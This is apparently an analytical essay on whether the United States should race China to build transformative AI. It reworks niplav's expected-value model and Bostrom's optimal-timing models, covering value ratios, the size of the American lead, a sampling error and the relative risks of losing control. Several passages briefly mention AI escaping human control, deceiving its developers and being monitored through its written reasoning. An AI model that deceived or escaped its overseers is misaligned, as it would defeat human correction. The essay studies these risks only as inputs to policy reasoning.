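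Small differences between states can then have a large effect. If a Chinese success scored just 10% lower than an American one on each of the five factors, it would be worth 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59%, as much. If the Chinese risk were 15%, an American risk of up to about 50% would then be acceptable.

This undermines one of niplav's reasons for choosing close values. If nearly all governments perform poorly, their values may be close in absolute terms, but the acceptable risk depends on their ratio. If an American success achieves 2% of what is possible and a Chinese success achieves 1%, both are dismal, but the American one is still worth twice as much. niplav's argument works only if governments fail to about the same degree.

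It is also unclear which differences between the states would matter most. Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate that, if there is no limit to how good a future can be, an ideal society filling only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the best feasible value, since people could reach some 20 billion galaxies. A state's willingness to settle distant galaxies could then matter more than its record on free speech. niplav wonders how expansionist China would be, and recalls that the Ming dynasty suddenly stopped its great sea voyages, for reasons historians still dispute. On the same assumption, a similar decision about space would forfeit nearly all of the feasible value.

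Views that do set a limit can be just as demanding. If they add up the good and the bad separately, a civilisation spread across every reachable star system might not be mostly great because of one star system's worth of suffering. A government that tolerated a little cruelty would then score far below one that tolerated none. Values as close together as niplav's fit better with a less demanding view, on which widespread comfort and freedom achieve most of the possible value.

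But even a small target can be easy to hit if people aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) notes that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because engineers aim to build them. MacAskill once thought the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was below 1% of what it could be. These arguments raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%.

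The comparison between states depends on what would lead people to the target. If almost everyone who thought long enough would discover what is good and want to bring it about, even a dictator might reach it, and the values assigned to the two states would be close. Forethought found that a surprising number of readers of its drafts held this view, but it doubts that a dictator who learned what was good would necessarily care. It puts more hope in bargains between people with different values. If one group mainly wants a pleasant life near home and another wants to fill distant galaxies with happy beings, both can get nearly everything they want.

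Such bargains are less likely to help if power is concentrated, because the few people in charge may not include anyone with the right values. This favours whichever state would spread power among more people. When groups bargain, one might also threaten to create something another finds horrible, and carrying out even a few such threats could destroy much of the value.

Someone who can't decide between these possibilities should average the values, not the ratios. Suppose there is a 50% chance that people would converge on what is good, making an American success worth 0.5 and a Chinese one 0.45. If they wouldn't converge, the successes are worth 0.01 and 0.001. The ratios of Chinese to American value are 0.9 and 0.1, which average 0.5. But the average values are 0.2255 for a Chinese success and 0.255 for an American one, a ratio of about 0.88. The possibility in which China does far worse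 barely affects this ratio, because the future is then nearly worthless whichever state succeeds.

### Whether value is all or nothing

*Beyond Existential Risk* divides the benefit of an action into *existential impact*, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe, and *trajectory impact*, which comes from changing the value of the future if no catastrophe occurs. With niplav's numbers, racing's lead over letting China build alone is mostly trajectory impact. Racing lowers the average catastrophe risk from 15% to 14.7%, which contributes about 0.003 to the lead, and raises the average value of success from 0.85 to about 0.884, which contributes the other 0.029 (own calculation).

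The case for racing in the 2024 calculation therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption that some successes are better than others. If every success were equally good, the two branches would be nearly tied. The consortium's lead over racing depends less on this assumption, because about half of that lead comes from lower risk.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that likely futures may be either very good or very bad, because many sufficiently good civilisations would eventually find the best course. Even then, the successes of different states could differ in value. If an American success had a 20% chance of leading to a very good future and a Chinese one had a 10% chance, the Chinese success would be worth about half as much. People would then be estimating a probability instead of a degree of goodness, which might be easier.

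*Beyond Existential Risk* rejects the two-group picture. A permanent dictator could aim for almost anything, so the result could fall anywhere between the best and the worst. Different groups might also divide up space and use their shares differently. If a tenth of space went to people who used it in the best possible way and the rest was wasted, the future would achieve about 10% of its potential. Who developed the AI first might then matter mainly because it affected how large a share each group got.

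The two-group picture would be more plausible if the best uses of resources were thousands of times better than the rest, since anything else would then be close to worthless by comparison. The evidence on this is thin. In one survey the paper cites, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next. But people's sense of brightness or loudness grows much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and pleasure may behave similarly. The paper takes no position, and notes that even if the best uses were that much better, dividing up space would leave many futures between the two groups.

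### False precision

One reader told niplav that a numerical approach was futile with so many arbitrary inputs, and that simply ranking the outcomes would be more honest. niplav replied that calculating an expected value takes both probabilities and values, so a ranking isn't enough. niplav also thought that trying harder to estimate something is unlikely to make people less accurate on average.

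niplav is right about rankings. People with ratios of 0.89 and 0.1 agree that an American success is better, but they disagree about whether a 50% American risk is acceptable. The reader also used numbers to make the point, by describing extreme pessimists as people who would value a complete halt at more than 0.2 and every national project at 0.

The inputs don't always need to be precise, either. If we keep niplav's risks and small penalty for a Chinese success in a race, racing is better than standing aside as long as a Chinese success without a race is worth less than about 96% as much as an American one. Someone who is sure only that the figure is between 30% and 90% can therefore conclude that racing is better. With risks of 60% in a race and 45% without one, the threshold falls to about 57%, and the same person can't tell which option is better (own calculation).

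A more serious objection is that the ratio may have no definite value, even for someone who has thought carefully about all the evidence. They can find reasons for a high number and reasons for a low one, but have no way to decide how to weigh them against each other. They could then honestly give only a range, such as 0.3 to 1.2. If they were just unsure which number in the range was correct, they could take a weighted average, but here any set of weights would be arbitrary too.

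With that range and a Chinese risk of 15%, the acceptable American risk could be as high as 75%. At the other end of the range, even a perfectly safe American attempt would be slightly worse than the Chinese one. An American attempt with a 10% risk is therefore neither better nor worse than the Chinese attempt. The two aren't equally good either, because then cutting the American risk to 9% would make the American attempt better, and with a range this wide it doesn't.

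People make reasonable everyday decisions without worrying about this, because they understand roughly how things work and have seen similar decisions turn out well. They have no such experience with superintelligence or governments that last for a million years. Moorhouse and MacAskill list many ways in which a rich and free society could still lose most of its potential value, and expect the list to be far from complete. For example, a society might give digital minds too few rights and exploit them, or give them full voting rights and lose whatever is distinctive about human values. It is hard to say whether the United States or China would be more likely to make either mistake.

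Defenders of definite numbers can point to skilled forecasters, who beat chance on complicated political questions without understanding every cause. But wars and elections depend on fairly familiar human behaviour, and forecasters' estimates of AI risk still differ by several orders of magnitude after long debate. Even an intuition slightly better than chance is only one more reason to weigh with the others, and may not be enough to decide the overall judgement.

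Another reply is that unknown considerations shouldn't cancel known ones. If China's record of repression is a reason to expect a worse future, the possibility of reasons nobody has thought of doesn't obviously remove it. This seems right, but the known reasons also conflict. They include the chance of an American power grab and the possibility that national origin won't matter in the long run.

The objection is weaker on a person-affecting view. We know much more about how governments treat people alive today than about how they would settle galaxies, so the range should be narrower. Niplav's remarks about ordinary life in China also become relevant evidence.

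Some comparisons also hold across a very wide range of values for success. If the United States cuts its own catastrophe risk from 10% to 5% and nothing else changes, the expected value of its attempt rises by about 5.6% whether its success is worth 0.95 or 0.01, because any value above zero cancels out of the comparison.

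## Which state comes first, and how likely it is to lose control

The 2024 calculation gives the United States a one-year lead over China, but the United States wins only 53% of the simulated races because of how the simulation draws the two dates. A more realistic method roughly triples the advantage of racing over letting China build alone, though plausible changes to the catastrophe risks can eliminate it.

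### Why a one-year lead became nearly a coin toss

Suppose two people are walking to the same village at the same speed, one a mile ahead of the other, and nobody knows whether the village is five miles away or twenty. Their arrival times are hard to predict, but the one ahead will get there first either way. If we drew a separate random distance for each walker, the one behind would often arrive first just because we had drawn them a shorter walk.

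niplav's simulation does something similar. In 42% of draws, one state's date comes from the cluster in the mid-2030s and the other's from the cluster around 2060, as if the technology took as much computing power as a human brain's development in one country and as much as the whole of evolution in the other. The average winning margin is about 16 years (own calculation), so a one-year lead barely counts.

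A reader of the post suggested a better method. We draw the American date as before, then get China's date by adding a lag to it. The lag averages one year, with a standard deviation of one year. China now comes first only when the lag turns out to be negative, which happens about 16% of the time, and the United States comes first the other 84%. With niplav's other inputs unchanged, the race is worth:

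**0.84 × 0.855 + 0.16 × 0.64 ≈ 0.82**

China building alone is still worth 0.72, so racing's advantage grows from about 0.03 to about 0.10. The United States would now need about a 38% chance of forming an international consortium, up from 12%, to justify giving up the race to try. Benjamin, who finds a 10% chance believable but not a 20% chance, would have a much stronger reason to keep racing. If the United States stands aside, transformative AI is also delayed by an average of about five years, down from about twelve.

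The new method also changes which risks matter. China's risk of losing control in a race has little influence because China seldom wins, and racing would still be better than standing aside even if that risk were 90%. The American risk matters more. Racing is now better than standing aside if the American risk is below about 22%, up from about 16% under the previous method (own calculation).

### The revised version

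niplav liked the reader's suggestion and expected it at least to reduce the variance. A later note under the post says that niplav had made China's date depend on the American one, and that the values "didn't change perceptibly".

The mean for the race branch should have risen from 0.754 to 0.82, and its variance should have fallen by about a third, from 0.123 to 0.080 (own calculation). Sampling error is far too small to hide changes of that size, and the discrepancy is unexplained.

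The software may be the cause. In squigglepy, the library niplav used, a variable can stand for a distribution rather than a particular set of numbers. If a programmer defines China's date as the American date plus a lag, the program might reuse the American date it has already drawn or draw a new one. The documentation of *squiggle.c*, a similar library, illustrates the problem with a variable *a* and a variable *b* defined as twice *a*. Dividing *b* by *a* should always give 2, but the results vary if the program draws *a* afresh each time. According to the same documentation, a squigglepy user can't tell from the code whether the program will reuse a number or draw a new one.

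niplav's original code samples each state's dates with a separate command. If the revised code did the same, it would have added China's lag to a new American date, unrelated to the one it was then compared with. The United States would again win about 53% of races and the race would again be worth about 0.754, which fits niplav's report. This doesn't prove that niplav made the mistake, but anyone repeating the exercise can avoid it by sampling the American dates once and adding the lag to those same numbers.

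The documentation for *Squigglepy* also describes a function that correlates two distributions. If we use only the two early clusters, a correlation of 0.5 gives the United States only 58% of the wins, and reaching 84% takes a correlation of 0.98 (own calculation). The correlation has to be that high because two forecasts can share most of their uncertainty and still differ by several years.

### How large the lead is

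A state's chance of coming first depends on the size of its lead relative to the uncertainty about that lead. The table keeps niplav's risks and values, and uses a standard deviation of one year for the lead throughout (own calculation).

| Average American lead | Chance that the US is first | Value of racing | Break-even chance of a consortium |
|---|---|---|---|
| China ahead by 6 months | 31% | 0.71 | 0% |
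| None | 50% | 0.75 | 10% |
| 3 months | 60% | 0.77 | 18% |
| 6 months | 69% | 0.79 | 26% |
| 1 year | 84% | 0.82 | 38% |
| 2 years | 98% | 0.85 | 50% |

In the first row, standing aside is better than racing even if no consortium forms. Racing becomes the worse choice once China is more than about three and a half months ahead. If the uncertainty about a one-year lead were two years instead of one, the results would match the six-month row.

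Estimates of the lead cover most of this range, partly because they measure different things. Some measure resources, such as computing power or money. Late in 2025, Astral Codex Ten estimated that the United States had ten times as much total computing power available for AI as China, and treated that as a lead of one to two years. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI. Even with a high estimate of $56 billion for Chinese government funding, the Chinese total is about a quarter of American private investment.

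Comparisons of the models themselves give smaller estimates of the American lead. ChinaTalk estimates six to seven months. In the best-known scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, China stays three to six months behind through 2028. It tries to catch up by stealing American algorithms and finished models, but never quite does, mainly because it lacks computing power. This gap is an assumption in an imagined future, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison of existing models.

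A country with ten times its rival's computing power could still lead by only six months if the rival can copy its advances. Astral Codex Ten notes that most advances by one country quickly spread to the other, through publication or theft. The follower therefore spends less than the leader did to learn what works. It is hard to predict whether this will continue until transformative AI is built. If companies kept their best systems for internal use, those systems would be harder to copy, and the lead might move closer to what the difference in computing power implies.

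The lead in computing power could also shrink. Astral Codex Ten cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. If Washington let American companies sell advanced chips to China, the ratio would fall to about two. If the two countries' total computing power eventually settled at that ratio, the American lead would be only about four to seven months, assuming that a tenfold advantage equals a lead of one to two years (own calculation).

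The United States has since lifted its ban on selling China the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip at least a generation behind the newest. In 2026 China was turning these chips down to build up its own chip industry, so the American advantage currently depends partly on a decision China could reverse. In Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, the size of the lead also depends on whether the United States tightens or loosens its export controls.

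How soon transformative AI arrives affects the lead too. Astral Codex Ten reports that China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chip production. If transformative AI comes within that time and needs far more computing power than today's systems, the chip shortage could set China back by several years. If it comes around 2060, we can infer almost nothing from today's shortage about who will be ahead. The United States is therefore more likely to lead if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues forecast, than if transformative AI arrives in niplav's late cluster. If the one-year lead applied only in the early cluster and both countries were equally likely to win in the late cluster, the United States would win about 74% of races. Racing would be worth 0.80, and the break-even chance of a consortium would be about 30% (own calculation).

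China may be counting on a lead in applying AI rather than in developing it. In Astral Codex Ten's account, its strategy is to accept models a year or two behind and put them to work sooner in factories, robots and weapons. On this account, the gap doesn't alarm most Chinese leaders because they don't seem to expect superintelligence. A lead in applications doesn't change who first has transformative AI, which is what the probabilities in the table describe. But it could make an American success less valuable to the United States, which would then face a rival with more automated factories and a better-equipped army.

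### What a lead can buy

A state that is ahead can spend some of its lead on safety. Another of niplav's readers objected that if China is well behind, the best way to race is to use the spare time to reduce risk rather than finish as fast as possible. niplav agreed, and thought earlier dates and a wider gap might change the model's result.

A pause is easier to justify when the American lead is longer. With an average lead of one year, a three-month pause lowers the American chance of being first from 84% to 77%, and is worthwhile if it cuts the American catastrophe risk from 10% to below about 8%. With a two-year lead, a cut to 9.6% is enough, while with a six-month lead the risk would have to fall to about 6.5% (own calculation). Export controls and better security against theft could therefore reduce catastrophe risk by lengthening the lead, but only if American developers use the extra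 time for safety.

Many safety measures would slow AI developers much less than a three-month pause would. The American safety bills of 2025 would mainly have required large developers to publish their safety policies, test for dangerous abilities and protect whistleblowers. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the tests would cost about $25 million for a model that costs $25 billion or more to train. It also reports that people at AI companies put the total closer to 1% of training costs, once staff time, complexity and delay are included. If the next round of demands added another 1%, a tenfold advantage in computing power would fall to about 9.8-fold.

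By the same conversion as before, that amounts to a delay of three to six days. Even six days would be worth it if the rules lowered the American risk by slightly more than a tenth of a percentage point (own calculation). The rules therefore need only a small effect to justify the delay, although it is reasonable to doubt that disclosure rules do much about a superintelligence that nobody can control.

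### Which state is more likely to lose control

niplav gives China twice the American risk in a race, mainly because fewer people there seem to work on the alignment problem. Most research on how AI might escape human control, and on how to prevent this, has come from Western countries. Chinese safety research is growing, but probably far fewer people there have thought hard about superintelligence. Part of the difference simply reflects the West's lead in AI research generally, so it might shrink if China caught up. And in a world where China had become good enough to come first, its safety researchers would probably also be better than they are now.

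Another reason to expect a higher risk from a Chinese win, regardless of Chinese competence, is that it would usually follow a close race in which neither side felt able to slow down. China is behind, so if it does come first, its lead will probably be small. In the version with linked dates, China's average lead when it wins is about six months, compared with about fifteen months when the United States wins (own calculation). By the same reasoning, an American win by two months should carry a higher risk than one by two years, but the calculation gives both 10%.

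niplav had several reasons for not putting the Chinese risk above 20%. The one niplav endorses most strongly is central control. If Xi Jinping concluded that advanced AI could destroy humanity, he could probably get the whole government to act on it, for instance by nationalising the laboratories or auditing all of them. An American president who reached the same conclusion would start a partisan argument. niplav also thinks a technical education helps leaders tell real solutions from false ones, and points out that Xi studied chemical engineering. This seems a weak reason, since a degree from the 1970s is little preparation for judging whether a neural network is deceiving its developers.

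Central control would also reduce competition between companies within China. But it would carry out a leader's mistaken orders just as efficiently, and the leader can't respond to a danger without hearing about it. Officials in authoritarian systems often hide bad news, as Soviet officials did at Chernobyl, because whoever reports a problem may be blamed for it. A worried engineer at a Chinese laboratory could warn superiors privately, but going public would be a serious risk. So if a Chinese laboratory reports no accidents, that is only weak evidence that it hasn't had any. China's record in the COVID-19 pandemic is evidence of both the benefits and the risks of central control. The government suppressed information about the virus's origins but then controlled the spread for a long time, and niplav tentatively rates its response above the West's.

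The Chinese Communist Party's determination to stay in power may be a safeguard. A government that tolerates no rival organisation has good reason to fear a data centre full of AIs cleverer than its officials. It may be quicker to shut down an AI it can't control than a government that hesitates to interfere with private companies would be. After meeting a member of China's Politburo who took the danger of an AI takeover very seriously, Geoffrey Hinton reportedly said he thought China was more likely than the United States to do something about it. But one conversation with one official is weak evidence of what the party would do if stopping meant losing a race.

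China's actions so far show that it will sometimes accept slower progress in AI, though not necessarily for safety. It has turned down American chips to become more industrially independent, which slows its laboratories. The government has also publicised court rulings that protect workers from losing their jobs to AI, which makes AI less profitable for companies that adopt it. Both decisions suggest that AI isn't China's first priority. A government that doesn't expect superintelligence can easily accept a delay, but it may also see little reason to spend money on controlling one.

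The American record on slowing down is not encouraging either. In 2023 a widely signed open letter called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and the laboratories ignored it. In 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge not to train a system unless it could guarantee that its safety measures were adequate. A company that says it wants to slow down may not do so while its competitors carry on. American voters could force companies to slow down, and polls show that many voters distrust AI, but both parties want to beat China.

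This evidence doesn't justify a precise ratio between the Chinese and American risks of losing control. The smaller number of Chinese safety researchers and the likelihood of a close race are reasons to think China would be more likely than the United States to lose control in a race. Deciding whether the United States should stand aside requires comparing a hurried United States with a China that has time to be careful, and the evidence on that comparison is much less clear.

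### How much care can achieve

niplav's main reason for keeping the risks close together is that success may depend mostly on whether alignment is easy or hard, and only a little on how much effort people make. A reader replied that this assumes the conclusion, because the usual objection to a race is that it favours whoever puts the least effort into safety. niplav conceded that the emphasis may have been a mistake, since the model's own numbers respond quite strongly to effort.

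As a simple interpretation of the published risks, suppose alignment is so easy in 80% of possible worlds that every developer succeeds, and hard in the other 20%. Each developer would then have to fail in the following share of the hard worlds to match its published risk (own calculation).

| Developer | Catastrophe risk | Share of hard worlds in which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| China, racing | 20% | 100% |
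| China, alone | 15% | 75% |
| United States, racing | 10% | 50% |
| International consortium | 2% | 10% |

In the published numbers, given plenty of time, a consortium solves nine in ten of the hard cases and China solves only one in four. If time is the consortium's main advantage, China should gain more from it than these numbers imply. If China's risk of losing control fell by the same proportion as the risk falls between a racing United States and the consortium, it would drop from 20% to 4%. China building alone would then be worth about 0.82, as much as the race with linked dates. The published numbers are easier to accept if the consortium's main advantage is the pooled expertise of many countries.

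### Two ways to reverse the result

With the published race value of 0.754, standing aside is better than racing if China's risk when it builds alone is below about 11%, instead of 15%. This change is small given that niplav guessed the risk. One reader, who had built a similar model and found racing was bad, thought an unhurried China would be safer than a racing United States, which would put China's risk below 10%. At exactly 10%, standing aside is worth 0.765.

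Linking the two states' dates makes this reversal harder. China's risk when it builds alone would have to fall below about 7% if the average American lead is six months, and below about 3% if it is one year. With a two-year lead, even a risk-free Chinese project would only tie with the race, because niplav values China's success at 0.85 (own calculation). People who think the United States is well ahead therefore need a stronger reason for it to stand aside than the hope that China would be somewhat more careful.

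niplav's own later risk estimates, about 60% in a race and 45% without one, are a much stronger reason. They already put standing aside ahead, at 0.47 to 0.35, when the dates were drawn separately. Linking the dates raises the value of racing only to 0.37, and even a certain American win would raise it only to 0.38. Better sampling can't rescue it, because the extra risk costs more than an American victory could gain.

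niplav's explanation for these high figures is that fairly obvious safety methods, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning, will probably work if alignment is easy. Most of the remaining danger is in the worlds where alignment is genuinely hard and obvious methods don't help. A race is especially harmful there, because solving a hard problem takes the time that a race uses up.

The two sets of inputs differ on whether racing makes catastrophe more likely. In the published version with linked dates, the average risk is about 12% in a race and 15% when China builds alone, so racing is both safer and more likely to produce an American success. In niplav's later estimates, racing cuts the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 55% to 40%, preserving about 73% of it. If both states face the same risk in a race and the United States has a one-year lead, racing is the better choice only if it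 preserves at least 92% of that chance (own calculation).

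## What an earlier or later arrival is worth

A state that stays out of a race also delays transformative AI, by about five years on average if the 2024 calculation links the two states' dates. A consortium would take twenty years longer to build it than a racing United States. niplav's sum assigns no value to the delays themselves.

A delay can change the expected value in five ways:

- Safety researchers have longer to reduce the risk of catastrophe.
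- Some of the people alive today die before they can benefit.
- Another disaster, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, may come first.
- Stars burn out and galaxies move out of reach, leaving humanity less to use.
- Governments change, and a different state may take the lead.

For a single developer that is sure to build the technology eventually, waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as:

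**yearly growth in the chance of avoiding catastrophe + yearly growth in the value of success > share of that value lost each year**

Suppose another year of safety work would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 80% to 82%, a relative increase of 2.5%, and would improve nothing else. Waiting is then worthwhile if deaths, other disasters and lost resources during that year reduce the value of success by less than about 2.5%. People disagree most about the size of that loss.

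### If every future generation counts

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom summarizes the main result of his earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste* (2003): on the impersonal view, even a very long delay in technological progress can be the best choice if it lowers existential risk. Resources go to waste while humanity waits, but that loss is tiny compared with what extinction would destroy.

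Suppose that humanity could use its resources for a billion years and loses them at a steady rate while it waits. A ten-year delay would then lose one part in a hundred million of those resources, and cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of ten million years (own calculation). In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom quotes a similar 2013 claim by Bostrom that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. With a billion years at stake, that cut would justify a ten-year delay.

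This reasoning fails for anyone with a *pure time preference*, who cares less about something just because it happens later. At 3% a year, postponing the whole future by one year reduces its value by about 3%, so delay is again a large loss. Most people who hold the impersonal view reject such a preference, because it implies that a life in 2100 matters about a ninth as much as the same life today.

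Lost resources therefore hardly matter on the impersonal view, but the risk of other disasters does. Bostrom credits Binder (2021) with a very simple model of this tradeoff, in which the only aim is to reach a good outcome before something else destroys humanity. If the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, each year of waiting loses 0.1% of the expected value of success. The best time to build is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to 0.1% a year.

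Under this rule, if catastrophe risk falls by 10% of its current level each year and the background risk is 0.1%, people should wait until catastrophe risk is just under 1%. Starting from 20%, that takes about 29 years (own calculation). If safety work did not reduce the risk, waiting would be pointless however dangerous the technology was, because the risk would be the same next year and another disaster might happen in the meantime.

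As a rougher test, *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk* suggests that delay tends to reduce total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other existential risks combined, and to increase it otherwise. This is a reasonable first guess, but it leaves out how quickly the AI risk would fall. The other risks may also change during a delay. Bostrom expects that AI just short of full capability could spread the means to make bioweapons or help start a major war. A pause could also create a *hardware overhang*, in which chips keep improving while AI development stands still, making progress abrupt and more dangerous when it resumes.

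A government may use a higher figure for background risk than humanity should. If its leaders believe there is a 1% chance each year that an enemy will destroy or overthrow them, and they care mainly about that, then under the same rule they would build once catastrophe risk falls to about 9%, rather than waiting until it falls to 1%.

On the impersonal view, the consortium's twenty extra years lower its value only slightly. With a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year, its value falls from 0.98 to 0.96, still far above the race's 0.754. The race would be worth more only if that risk exceeded about 1.3% a year, or about 0.9% if the simulation links the states' dates, where the race is worth 0.82 (own calculation).

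### If only people now alive count

In 2026, Bostrom reaches very different conclusions from his earlier ones by asking only what would be best for existing people. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation, and rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. The operation might kill the patient, but without it the disease will, and about 170,000 people already die every day.

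His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, roughly the difference between world life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). With it, he assumes medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

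If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives a longer expected life when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40. That holds for any risk below about 97%. The general condition for launching is:

**x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀)**

Here m₀ (1/40) and m₁ (1/1,400) are the yearly chances of dying before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after it. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the limit rises to 98.6%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years of life and doesn't improve its quality, the limit falls to 33%.

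The 97% limit applies only if people can't launch later, but they can. It also depends on everyone getting the treatment. If only one person in ten got the extra years, the average remaining life after success would be 176 years and the limit would be about 77% (own calculation). The other nine would take the same risk of death for no gain. Bostrom notes that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, but his paper doesn't cover who develops the technology. niplav models that question but leaves out the part of the problem that Bostrom models.

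### How long to wait

In the next model, people can choose the date. Catastrophe risk starts at p₀ and falls at a steady rate *r*, while people keep dying at the rate m₀. The launch date with the longest expected life is:

**t = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]**

If the result is negative, the best time is now. The same formula also gives a target level of risk to wait for, (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r), which is about 19% if the risk falls by 10% a year. This rule is nearly the same as Binder's, but it uses the yearly chance that a person dies instead of the yearly chance that humanity goes extinct. A person's yearly chance of dying is 25 times humanity's if the background risk of extinction is 0.1%, which is why the target is 1% on the impersonal view and 19% on the person-affecting view.

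*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for many combinations, including these:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
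| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays are worthwhile when safety improves at a moderate rate, and mostly when the starting risk is high. A short delay is enough if safety improves very fast, because the work is soon done, and waiting achieves little if safety barely improves.

These delays are probably too short, because the model overstates how many people would die in the early years. If one person in 40 died each year, about 200 million people would die in the first year. The real figure is about 62 million, or 0.8% of the population. Both death rates are compatible with an average of 40 remaining years, since most people alive today are young and will die decades from now. About a third as many people would therefore die during a short delay as the model implies. If the risk starts at 20% and falls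 by 10% a year, using today's death rate in the formula raises the best delay from eight months to about eleven years. The true answer is somewhat below eleven, because the death rate of today's population will rise as it ages (own calculation).

The averages also hide a conflict between people. In the same example, someone with ten years to live should want a launch as soon as the risk is below about 48%. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom assumes after success, so waiting another year adds almost nothing to their risk of dying. He argues that giving priority to the worst off shortens the best delay, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. Someone who thinks that life beyond about seventy adds little would conclude the opposite, because the young would then have the most to lose. Bostrom argues that this view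 confuses age with the ill health and loneliness that now come with it.

### Discounting, quality of life and dislike of risk

A pure time preference of 3% a year makes existing people more cautious. At that rate, 1,400 years are worth as much as about 33 undiscounted years, and 40 years as much as about 18, so the longer span is worth less than twice as much as the shorter one instead of 35 times as much. If the only options are to launch now or never, the highest acceptable risk drops from 97% to about 44% (own calculation). If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best choice changes from launching now to waiting 29 years.

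Higher quality of life has the opposite effect. If later life is twice as good, launching now is again best in that case, even with discounting. Further improvements soon make little difference, because once success is attractive enough, almost all that matters is the chance of living to see it, and even a thousandfold improvement doesn't change that chance.

Discounting can also shorten the wait. With a 50% starting risk and a 10% yearly fall, a 3% discount rate lengthens the best delay from 9.4 to 11.3 years if life after success is no better than life now. If it is ten times better, the same discount rate shortens the delay from about 9 years to about 4, because an impatient person doesn't want to wait for the improvement. (The 9 years is an own calculation and the other figures come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.)

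So far the models treat 1,400 years as exactly 35 times as good as 40. Few people would agree to a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. Economists represent this reluctance with a curve on which each extra year is worth a little less than the one before. Bostrom sets the curvature at 0.26, where 0 is a straight line, using studies of how patients value extra years. At that curvature, a person would accept at most a 40% risk of death to double their remaining life.

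The choice of curvature matters a great deal. In the choice between launching now and never, without discounting, the highest acceptable risk falls as follows (own calculation):

| Curvature | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 0.26 | 93% |
| 0.5 | 83% |
| 0.9 | 30% |

Jones (2024) studied a related question, how long a planner should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. In Bostrom's summary, the best running time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. People who are already comfortable gain little from being ten times richer, so they should accept little risk for it. They should accept much more if the AI also makes people live longer, because extra years of life lose their value more slowly than extra goods do, and richer people have more reason to want those years.

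The case for accepting a large risk on behalf of existing people therefore depends more on medicine than on wealth. If success made each remaining year 50% better but added no years, people should accept a risk of at most a third. Bostrom acknowledges that an effective treatment for ageing that didn't need superintelligence would remove much of the reason to hurry. He calculates delays for a world with such a treatment, but doesn't estimate how likely the treatment is.

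### Waiting before or after the technology exists

A year of delay may achieve more at some times than at others. Bostrom expects safety progress to be fastest just after a full system exists but before its developer deploys it widely, because researchers can then test the system itself and use it in their work. He advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching the capability quickly and pausing before using it fully.

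In one of his scenarios, the capability is five years away and risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once the system exists, risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% for a year, then slowly. The best pause after the system exists is 9.4 months if the risk today is 20%, and 1.3 years if it is 50%. If the developer could also skip the first five years, the best plan at either starting risk would be to skip them and then pause for 1.3 years. These results assume a 3% discount rate, later life that is twice as good, and the curvature of 0.26.

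The advice to hurry follows from rates that are assumed, not measured. If researchers need years of slow theoretical work that no test can replace, rushing to build the system would deprive them of that time. The pause also has to be possible when it is needed. A leading state could use its lead to pause, but ChinaTalk estimates the American lead at six to seven months, which is shorter than either pause.

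Bostrom also finds that a fixed pause is worse than a plan that responds to evidence. In his model with safety tests, the developer launches early if a system keeps passing and waits if it keeps failing. In one scenario, the tests lengthen the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lower the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. The tests help only if the people in charge are willing to stop after a failure.

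### Objections to the person-affecting results

Haggstrom calls the attitude behind such work reckless. He complains that the paper leaves out future generations, measures well-being rather than what people want, and ignores consent. He thinks most people would refuse even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence.

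He cites no survey, but the guess is believable. If people cared only about lifespan, refusing a 1% risk would mean they consider 1,400 years of life at most about 1% better than 40, which hardly anyone believes. More likely, they also care about things the model leaves out, such as whether humanity survives.

A reader makes a similar point in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, writing that people want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and want to be able to understand it. Bostrom replies that grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake, but the grandchildren may want to hurry for their grandparents' sake. He adds that AI could explain the world to people, most of whom don't understand the technology they already use. He says the wish that the world not end belongs in an analysis of existential risk, which he put aside for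 possible later work.

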